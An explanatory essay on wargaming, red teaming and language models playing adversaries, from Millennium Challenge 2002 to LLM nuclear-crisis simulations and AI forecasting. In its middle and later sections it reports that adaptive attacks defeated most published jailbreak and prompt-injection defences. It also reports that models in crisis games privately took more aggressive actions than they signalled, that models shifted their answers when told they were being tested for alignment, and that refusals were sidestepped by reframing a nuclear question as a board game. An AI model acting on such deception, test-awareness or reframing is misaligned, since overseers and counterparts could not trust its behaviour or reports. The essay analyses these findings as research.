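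In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used longer games with more discussion. Their 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a country in a crisis with an equally strong nuclear rival. Schneider told The Record that she generally puts people in groups of four to six and has them take roles such as head of state or finance minister. Some teams had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, and some knew their own was vulnerable. Both were true of some teams and neither of others.

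Schneider and colleagues found that, contrary to what many scholars had expected, fear of being hacked created no immediate pressure to strike first. Teams that could hack their rival were more worrying, because overconfidence led them towards aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Teams with a vulnerable system tended to let lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch their weapons, which raises the risk of an accident.

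All the teams played the same country, so nobody played the enemy. The results therefore show how groups respond to a crisis, not how two sides respond to each other. It is doubtful that this was a wargame by Perla's definition. The design does make the teams easy to compare, since a live opponent would have given each team a different crisis.

### Whether players act as leaders would

It isn't yet clear whether experts play wargames differently from other people. Reddie (2024) lists the difference between "elite" and "non-elite" play as a sampling issue. In a 2022 review of experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found that scholars tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. This is mildly reassuring for wargames that use students or online volunteers, but the experiments he reviewed were not wargames, and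 an expert may know of moves that would never occur to a student.

Even if real ministers played the game, they might not know how they would behave in a real crisis. "Nobody can actually duplicate the strain that a commander is under", the American admiral Arleigh Burke said. Rubel finds that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in real life, because no lives are at stake, there may be no subordinates to protest at a dangerous order, and the players don't have to save anything for the day after the game ends. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost the ships carrying their landing forces because they had left them exposed.

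But players don't always treat a game lightly. Schneider and colleagues recount that Schelling thought participants could become so absorbed that the crisis seemed real, or at least possible. In 2018, the political scientist Reid Pauly examined the records of past American wargames and found that senior players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to say whether they were acting as leaders would or as they thought leaders should in front of colleagues.

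Comparing two versions of a game can remove some of this bias. If the lack of real danger makes every team 20 percentage points more likely to attack, the difference between teams with and without a way to hack the enemy will still be correct, but not if the lack of danger affects one group more than the other. For example, players who risk nothing may trust an untried cyberweapon more readily than a president would, and the game would then exaggerate leaders' overconfidence in such weapons.

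## Red teams and how they differ from real adversaries

A red team is a group assigned to think or act as the adversary to find faults in a plan or system. The security company could play out the thieves' moves in a wargame, pay someone to try to break into site A, or ask a colleague who had no part in the plan to explain why it will fail. All three are called red teaming, but they require different people and produce different evidence.

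### Three jobs that share a name

Official definitions of "red team" differ. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Pentagon's red teams in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), and its chairman called their record "mixed at best". The board applied the term to anyone who plays the adversary or challenges an organisation's thinking. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses it only for those who challenge thinking, and calls people who play the enemy a "red cell".

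A group playing the enemy has to make the choices the enemy would make. The ministry recommends a small group who know the adversary's politics, economy, culture, armed forces, laws and geography. They should work apart from the planners, if possible in a separate location, so that they don't learn the planners' intentions. They use the adversary's circumstances, beliefs, motives and values to work out its attitude to an issue, and then use that attitude to work out how it is likely to behave.

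People who attack a system to find its faults don't have to imitate any particular enemy. The defence company Leonardo announced in *Hackers, Spies and Saboteurs* (2025) that the ministry had hired it that year to manage simulated attacks on the armed forces' systems for three years. The Defense Science Board gives an older example, a US Navy team that has looked for ways to threaten American missile submarines since the early 1970s. The team's task is more like an engineer's, because it studies what physics and technology allow rather than what a foreign admiral might be thinking.

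Critics of a plan examine its reasoning. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests assembling four to eight people for that plan alone, some of them experts and others intelligent outsiders. They list the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones, which words like "typically" often signal. For each assumption, they ask what evidence supports it and what would happen if it were wrong. They may also suppose the plan has failed and trace the failure to a decision the planners could change. Critics of the guard's plan might have asked whether a ringing alarm always means a burglary.

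A red team that breaks into a system shows that the system has a fault. One that acts as a critic only raises doubts that someone still has to check, and one that plays the enemy guesses what the enemy would choose. Confusion between these roles was part of the dispute over the best-known red team.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, more than 13,500 American service members took part in a $250 million exercise that combined real troops with computer simulation. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", the command's new concept for fighting wars. In the scenario, set in 2007, the American (blue) side confronted a rogue commander in the Middle East.

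*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officers involved in the exercise. A red team of 90 people faced a blue team of 350. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who distrusted the ideas under test, led red. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, chose him because he was devious, and said publicly beforehand that red could win.

Van Riper expected the Americans to intercept his electronic messages, so he sent the most sensitive ones by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio before takeoffs. He described this in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it (National Security Archive, 2024).

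Blue opened with an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming whatever he did, so he struck first. His forces fired missiles from the land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. In Zenko's account, red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

Van Riper's report lists the small boats among several assets that had "minimal effects", but later retellings give them the main role. In Washingtonian's *The Power of Wargaming*, a swarm of them launches the cruise missiles, on orders carried by motorcycle or shouted from minarets.

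Kernan had real troops waiting to land, so he told the controllers, who refereed the exercise, to refloat the fleet. Van Riper complained that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because they had worked backwards from the number of ships blue needed to continue.

Even before the attack, red couldn't hinder blue's journey to the Gulf, and it couldn't start a major attack at night because blue didn't have enough staff for a night shift. After the attack, the controllers went much further. They forbade red to shoot at the aircraft bringing in blue's troops, made it leave air defences in the open for blue to destroy, and banned it from using chemical weapons. When blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, they had red surrender two. When blue couldn't find the red commander, they supplied a location for him every day until the date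 they had set for his death.

From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper told his team to obey them and stepped down as commander, six days into the exercise. He stayed as an adviser for the remaining 17 days, contrary to some accounts that he walked out.

### The organisers' defence

Kernan answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. The organisers had dozens of ideas and pieces of equipment to try, and only 36 hours with the transport aircraft. A real commander whose landing zone was contaminated with chemicals would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the troops taking part could do neither.

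He also had an explanation for the sinking. Peacetime rules confined the real ships to lanes close to the coast, and the simulation moved the imaginary fleet to match. This put the ships within sight of the shore, when the navy would normally have kept them beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

According to Van Riper's report, the organisers found that one of blue's missiles couldn't shoot down air-launched weapons in the model. A retired naval officer then recalculated the losses without any hits from such weapons and found that blue would have lost just one ship fewer. But the recalculation doesn't account for the fleet's position or the other missing defences, so the sinking is weak evidence that a real fleet would have been sunk.

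It is better evidence about blue's staff, who did not see the attack coming. They were testing operational net assessment, a new intelligence method meant to show how an enemy would react. They had some warning, since a mid-July assessment had noted that red seemed to be practising a simultaneous missile strike on a major ship, and on 26 July red rehearsed with about two thirds of its aircraft. The organisers accepted at least one unwelcome result. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments and could see both sides, admitted at the briefing that the method had "obviously" failed, and Kernan said it wasn't ready for use.

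Kernan also denied that anyone had settled the outcome in advance. But in a passage Zenko quotes, his own command's final report states that the controllers restricted red until "the end state was scripted", which guaranteed a blue victory. The Defense Science Board judged the event "more demonstration than experiment".

Refloating the ships was reasonable, because stopping after a few days would have wasted the troops' time and a second attempt can also teach something. Some later results are also valid regardless of what red was allowed to do. For example, blue's commander, aboard an aircraft, stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders. But blue's victory after 29 July doesn't show how its ideas would fare against an enemy free to choose his own moves, and officials who told the press that every major concept had been validated claimed far more than the exercise could support.

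### How a red team differs from an enemy

Even a red team with complete freedom would differ from a real opponent. One reason is mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons and values things as you do. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of Pearl Harbor. American officials knew that Japan's leaders thought war with the United States was risky and doubted they could win a long one, so the officials concluded that Japan wouldn't attack. Japan's leaders expected the Americans to accept the loss of their fleet and negotiate.

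When the blue team bombed the red team's communications in Millennium Challenge, the referees assumed that red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which blue could intercept. According to Van Riper, they gave up the assumption only after detailed briefings about red's use of couriers.

The usual remedy is to recruit experts on the adversary, but experts can disagree, and a sponsor can use the enemy's supposed character to rule out awkward moves. The exercise director refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, saying they didn't suit the personality of the commander he was playing. Van Riper replied that the profile he had been given clearly included a willingness to use them, but the commander was fictional, so neither claim could be checked against a real person.

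Testers who trained alongside the planners tend to overlook the same things the planners do. American missile-defence officials tried to avoid this by using novices. They asked about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees to devise ways of defeating the defences, and gave them no secret information. Successive groups used ordinary commercial electronics and machine tools to build countermeasures, several of which worked well enough to demonstrate in flight. The Defense Science Board couldn't tell whether this had changed the programme much.

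Red teams also have less time than real adversaries. A terrorist group can spend years on one attack, while a red team may have a few days. The navy's submarine team has had decades and steady funding, but few organisations will pay for that. Because formal red teams are slow and expensive, much of the UK Ministry of Defence's current handbook instead describes quick ways for planners to question their own work. These methods are affordable, but planners who use them are not independent of the plan, and the ministry concedes that arguing against your own plan is hard. It also warns that a half-hearted devil's advocate can be worse than none, because people come to trust a plan that nobody has properly tested.

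Red teams are often half-hearted because they have less at stake than an enemy fighting to survive. Choosing someone as determined as Van Riper helps, but he wanted to expose the weaknesses of ideas he thought dangerous, whereas the commander he was playing presumably wanted to stay in power. A real commander in that position might have thought a surprise attack on an American fleet too risky.

Red teams also have to obey rules that an enemy would ignore, because live exercises have budgets, safety limits and end dates. Kernan said he would rather test ideas of this kind in simulation, where the organisers can stop, reset and try again without keeping troops waiting. Red could then have fought freely on the computer while the troops practised their landing separately. When organisers have to restrain red, they can record what they forbade and why, so that nobody mistakes the result for that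 of a free contest.

Many armed forces still avoid the difficulty of simulating an adaptive opponent by scripting the enemy in their exercises. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, argue that officers in such exercises may learn to beat the scenario instead of learning to deal with an intelligent opponent. Because a free-thinking enemy requires experienced staff and long preparation, they propose using AI to generate one.

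A red team works for the people it is testing, and this is the hardest difference to remove. The Defense Science Board warns that a team may start guessing what its sponsor wants to hear. It recommends that a senior official outside the programme under test protect the team, an arrangement the submarine team has. Millennium Challenge had no such separation, because the command that had developed the ideas also directed the referees and picked red's commander.

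But a red team can also be too independent. Some of the missile-defence red teams had little contact with the designers, and their findings had little effect on the programme. A team that leaks its findings may lose all of its sponsor's trust. Van Riper's criticisms reached the *Army Times* after he emailed them to colleagues. The leak infuriated his superiors, but it is also the main reason people outside the Pentagon heard about the criticisms.

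### What a failed attack proves

A tester who breaks into a site has found a weakness, but if the tester fails, the site may be secure or the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

Suppose a site's owner thinks the site has a 50% chance of having a serious weakness, and that a red team would find such a weakness 70% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a serious weakness falls to 23%. If a second team with the same abilities but an unrelated background also finds nothing, it falls to 8%. But if the second team trained with the first and overlooks exactly the same things, the chance stays at 23%, however many such teams the owner hires.

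Fixing the faults that a red team finds can make a site look safer than it is. Suppose a site has ten weaknesses, and people with the red team's training would notice only seven. Once the owner repairs those seven, the team finds nothing in its next test, but a thief with a different background could still get in through any one of the remaining three.

Developers of AI systems have run into this problem when testing defences meant to stop users from extracting harmful information from language models and to stop outsiders from hijacking a model that is working for someone else. They often test these defences on a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. Like the guard's records of past thefts, the collection covers only attacks that people devised before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences,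 most of which had let through almost nothing in their developers' own tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. None of the 12 proved robust, just as KataGo kept losing to new adversaries after each repair.

These failure rates don't predict how often real attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a great deal of computing power, and for each defence they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, and a determined attacker is the right test of that. Their results would have been harder to interpret if the defences had held, because someone else might still have found a way through.

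Cryptographers can sometimes do better than a red team by proving that no attacker with limited computing power can break a code, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Such a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so it doesn't depend on a red team's imagination. But it covers only attacks on the code itself, and an attacker may still be able to get in by other means, such as bribing someone who has the key.

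## Language models playing the opponent

Good red teams are scarce and expensive, and organisers usually run a wargame only once. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write more of it, can play the enemy at any hour and start again as soon as the game ends. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) presented an early system, Snow Globe, in which models, people or both can fill any role. League and Dawson estimate in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months to play dozens.

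Cheap games can also be more varied. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that preparing scenarios by hand is costly and tends to favour the worst case. If every game opens with China fully mobilised and American forces out of position, China will always win. Organisers could try many other openings if AI helped write the scenarios.

Ataraxos and similar programs try to play well against any opponent. Wargamers instead ask a language model to behave as a particular enemy would, and they describe that enemy in the prompt, the written instructions the model receives. The games are therefore useful for prediction only if the simulated enemy resembles the real one.

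### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, giving 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next move. Then, without seeing the other's choice, each side chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action that didn't have to match it. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the rival couldn't tell it was an accident.

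The models chose from 30 actions and saw only a description of each. For the analysis, Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Returning to the starting positions scored 0, a major conventional operation 80, nuclear signalling 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons 450.

Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne calls the models generally accurate. An error of 85 points is small on a scale of about 1,100, but it is larger than the gap between a major conventional operation and nuclear signalling. It is also hard to judge without a comparison, such as the error from always forecasting that the rival will repeat its last move. GPT-5.2 tended to forecast milder moves than its rivals made, while Gemini tended to forecast more aggressive ones.

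Some of the worst prediction errors came at decisive moments. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which scores 850, and won.

The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time overall, but Gemini's matched only half the time. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which built trust, but 70% of its actions scoring between 200 and 500 were more aggressive than it had signalled. Its rivals had a record of this pattern and still failed to adapt. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatches to poor self-control, which looks like mirror imaging, since GPT-5.2 usually did what it had signalled. Payne describes the deception as spontaneous, but the game encouraged it by having the models choose a signal and an action separately.

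Deadlines changed the results. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest score in each game rose from 175 to 900. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. Gemini forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which escalated to all-out war under the accident rule.

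There were few games, and those with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. Even so, an analyst who had seen only the games without deadlines would have badly misjudged GPT-5.2.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. In about 650 choices, no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action they chose was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 7% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games.

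Never conceding anything is a serious fault in a simulated leader. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A simulation whose players never concede could not have produced that ending. The models' readiness to use nuclear weapons contrasts with the reluctance that Reid Pauly found among senior players in past American wargames.

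### Where the escalation comes from

Before Payne's work, a 2024 study of five models had also found that their behaviour was escalatory and hard to predict, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that models escalate because of their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length but says little about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their more cautious private discussions rarely reach the training data.

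League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected escalation but at first could not produce it. In their game, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute entered a crisis. The models playing them set their own aims and avoided war, and did so again when League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only after League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

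They suggest that models escalate because of the goals a game sets, not because of a general disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It set different goals, and it let the models describe their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the menu separately.

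If they are right about goals, an analyst can't use a model to learn whether an enemy would escalate without first deciding what the enemy wants. Adversarial risk analysis also depends on a guess about the enemy's goals, but it requires the analyst to state that guess as a probability, while in a prompt it may be a single sentence that nobody examines.

Other sentences in the prompt can matter as much. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times, then ten more times with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

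The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, whereas civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mainly because the chance of success and domestic support counted for less; the weight on civilian deaths showed no clear overall increase. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. But if a model playing an enemy leader recognises a test, as models sometimes do, both its decisions and its reasons for them may change.

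Researchers may even have to reword the prompt to get an answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in a board game.

### Models compared with people

In the best-known early comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues put 107 national security experts, in teams, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' responses broadly agreed with the experts' but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its decisions. This result counts against using language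 models to simulate a particular enemy, though the models tested were much weaker than those of 2026.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and menus of actions that students at American universities had used in four crisis exercises. Each menu had three to six options, so random picks would match the students' choices 17 to 33% of the time. In the first round, the models matched the students in 25 to 54% of decisions, with Grok lowest and Gemini highest. In the second round, they matched 16 to 33%, about the same as random picks would.

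Part of this fall may come from the choice of exercises. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. The study also had only one set of student choices for comparison, so it can't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. It does suggest that models imitate people better when the parties are dealing with a disaster together than when they are rivals. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning, which contrasts with the ruthlessness of Payne's players. How a model behaves as an opponent seems to depend heavily on the game.

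*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise run by George Mason University's National Security Institute, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés disagreed about whether to press on, as they might have against a good human red team.

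The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised this mixture of legal claims, deniable action and limited force. But the experts found the simulated Russia too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, and it lacked the sudden, disproportionate moves they associate with the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and gave weights to Russian institutions but contained little about how President Putin makes decisions. The pressure also tended to rise in small steps whatever NATO did. This is a worse fault than excessive calm, because an adaptive opponent would respond to NATO's actions.

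Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader, with rules for when he takes greater risks, such as after a humiliation. This would probably make the simulated Russia more convincing to the experts. But if the organisers write into the prompt that humiliation makes him take greater risks, the game can't provide evidence that it does. The experts could judge only whether the behaviour looked Russian, since nobody knows what Russia would have done.

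### Simulating ordinary people

Researchers have had more success simulating people who aren't enemies, partly because they can check the results. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices well in some experiments that differed from those in its training data.

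A model can predict choices well without understanding the situation. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of the tasks or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on some of those tasks. It had probably learned patterns in sequences of choices that hold whatever the task. A model that relies on such patterns could fail when an enemy faces a new situation, which is when a planner most needs a forecast.

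Other researchers build digital copies of particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The copies matched about 69% of the people's answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the copies were 85% as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing those answers.

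A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their digital copies in 19 studies. The copies' answers were about 75% accurate, but copies based only on facts such as age and income did just as well. The correlation between people's answers and their copies' was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If most people answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, copies that always answer 4 will usually be close, but they can't be used to predict who will answer 2.

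Detailed personal information improved the correlation, but the copies did worse on political questions than on questions about personality and social life. A planner facing a particular general needs to know how he differs from other generals, which is what these copies predict least well. The researchers could measure the failures because the real people answered the same questions and had no reason to mislead them, whereas an enemy's leaders would have good reason to mislead a planner.

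### A thousand runs of one model

Running a game many times reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a bias present in every run. Suppose the security company has a language model play the thief, and the thief raids site A in five games out of ten. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 81%. The guard should stand at A only if the true rate is above 37.5%, which is inside that interval, so he still doesn't know where to stand.

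The company then runs 1,000 games, and the model raids A in 500 of them. The interval is now 47 to 53%, and the guard confidently stands at A. But the model was trained on many stories in which burglars go for the most valuable goods, and real thieves in this town raid A only 30% of the time, so he should be at B. After ten games he at least knew that he was unsure. League and Dawson compare running more games with a biased model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

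Using several models helps if their errors differ. Suppose nine models each have an independent error of about 15 points, and all share a further 20-point error in the same direction because they were trained on the same books. Averaging their answers cuts the independent error to about 5 points but leaves the shared 20. Real models probably do share some bias. Solopova and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, and all 20 of Chupilkin's models moved in the same direction when told of a test.

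To detect a bias that models share, researchers have to compare them with something other than models. League and Dawson suggest calculated equilibrium strategies, human players and historical cases. Historical cases are a poor test if a model's training data included how they turned out. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Testing a model on such a case is like checking a bridge simulation against the data used to tune it.

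Running many games is more useful for finding out what could happen than for estimating how likely it is. A move that occurs in 0.3% of games has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 1,000, and people can then study it. But a move that the model never makes won't turn up at all, and concessions may have been such a move for Payne's players.

### Whether planners should use these games

Payne argues that models could test alliances and deterrence in thousands of varied games that would be too expensive to run with people. He adds that researchers must first establish where the models reason as people do. League and Dawson want a large programme of experiments for this purpose. They argue that the models should be compared with human players, who also have biases, rather than with perfection.

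Panda and Reddie think that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a war. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's replies, and search the game records for patterns. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model will ever play like a professional, because it has no grudges or favourites and doesn't forget things as people do. A prompt can tell the model to hold a grudge, but whoever writes the prompt has to know how the grudge would affect the enemy's decisions.

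The strongest opposition comes from *Position* (Matlin, 2026), which argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to outside checking, that a system is safe for a particular use. Matlin's main worry is that a model may both decide what a player attempts and describe the result, so its rulings could drive an escalation that no player chose. For now, Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI systems that influence decisions. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies and argued that models were rapidly approaching human experts at strategic planning. The two positions are compatible, since a model could plan well and still imitate a particular enemy poorly.

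Evidence about AI umpires supports the concern. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, took 378 player actions from nine games, kept the dice rolls fixed and had AI umpires set how high each roll had to be. When an umpire could set the required roll freely, running it again changed 14 to 16% of the outcomes. When it could only adjust a figure from the rulebook, 3 to 6% changed. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the outcomes that the rulebook alone would have given, but total successes changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. Epstein measured how consistent the rulings were, not whether they were correct.

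Matlin's requirement is reasonable when planners want to know how likely an enemy is to do something, because they have no other way to check the answer. It may be too strict when they only want ideas. If a model had generated the idea of throwing a stone through the window at site B, the security company could have timed the drive between the sites and seen that the trick would work, whether or not a real thief would think of it.

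## Whether superior intelligence closes the gap

Planning against an opponent may be hard only because the planners are human. A far more intelligent planner might find patterns in human behaviour that people miss, and simulate an enemy as reliably as an engineer simulates a bridge. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation and long-term strategy among the skills at which a machine might far surpass people, and he thought these skills could help it overcome intelligent opposition.

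The argument that intelligence closes the gap has five premises:

1. People's responses follow patterns.
2. A more intelligent system with more data models those patterns better than people can.
3. People can't hide their plans or randomise their choices well enough to prevent this.
4. Where prediction fails, stronger play and quick correction are enough.
5. Real conflicts are enough like the games in which programs already beat people.

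The argument is that the machine can win whether or not people are predictable. If they are, it can predict them, and if they aren't, it can play better than they do and recover faster from surprises. Showing that people are hard to predict would therefore not refute the argument.

### Habits in simple games

In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine to play matching pennies, which is the guard's game with two equally valuable sites. The machine looked for habits such as repeating a choice after a win. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3%. Luck alone would produce a result at least that good less than once in a billion tries.

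People playing rock-paper-scissors have similar habits. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students play 300 rounds each. The students chose each move close to a third of the time, as they would at equilibrium, but they tended to repeat a move after winning and change it after losing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a program that combined several simple pattern-finders. It played 300 rounds against each of 52 people and beat more than 95% of them.

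A small edge in each round is enough to win most long matches. A program that won 40% of rounds, lost 30% and tied the rest would finish ahead in about 98% of 300-round matches, even though it would lose three rounds for every four it won.

So people do follow patterns, at least when they choose quickly and have little at stake. But these programs were very simple, and we can't tell from them how many more patterns a far more intelligent program would find. Once a program has learned all of a player's habits, the remaining variation may be as unpredictable as a coin toss.

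### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting competitions give a better idea of what intelligence adds, because they cover elections, wars and business decisions. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition between people and machines. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the best AI came third in the spring, and that luck plays a large part because each season has only about fifty questions.

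Metaculus also matches ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points that summer, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. The institute's comparison is less direct, because it last collected their forecasts in 2024 and estimated how they would have done since. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed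 his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that part of the error in any forecast comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the limit this sets on accuracy.

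Suppose the best possible forecast gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70% will have an average squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% will average 0.22. No forecaster, however intelligent, can get below 0.21 without new information about the voters. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a real case, in which prediction markets for the box-office takings of new films improved by only 6% on a simple model that used screen counts and online search volume, although it argues that 6% is better than it sounds.

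The results so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but don't confirm it. Professional forecasters' lead over AI has almost disappeared in about a year, and nobody yet knows whether AI forecasters will level off at human performance or surpass it.

AI systems may also have reached the human standard partly by copying it. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, reports that an older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that demonstrably beat the market price supplied with the question. The superforecasters didn't either. A market price pools the judgement of many people, but most of an enemy's choices have no such price to copy.

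A planner also needs conditional forecasts, which are harder. The guard needs to know what the thief would do if the guard stood at A, and what the thief would do if the guard stood at B. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

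Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose the guard goes to B whenever he hears a rumour of a raid there, and the rumours are often right. Raids on B are then more common on nights when he is at B, but his presence doesn't cause them. To separate causation from correlation, the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Unlike with a real war, researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay the rest as often as they like.

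In addition, few of the people involved in these questions are trying to prove the forecasters wrong. One typical question in *FutureEval Spring Results* is how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and Tesla has no reason to change its deliveries to make Metaculus forecasts wrong. The competitions show that AI can match the best people at predicting events of this kind, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it can predict an enemy who would change his plans if he learned of the forecast.

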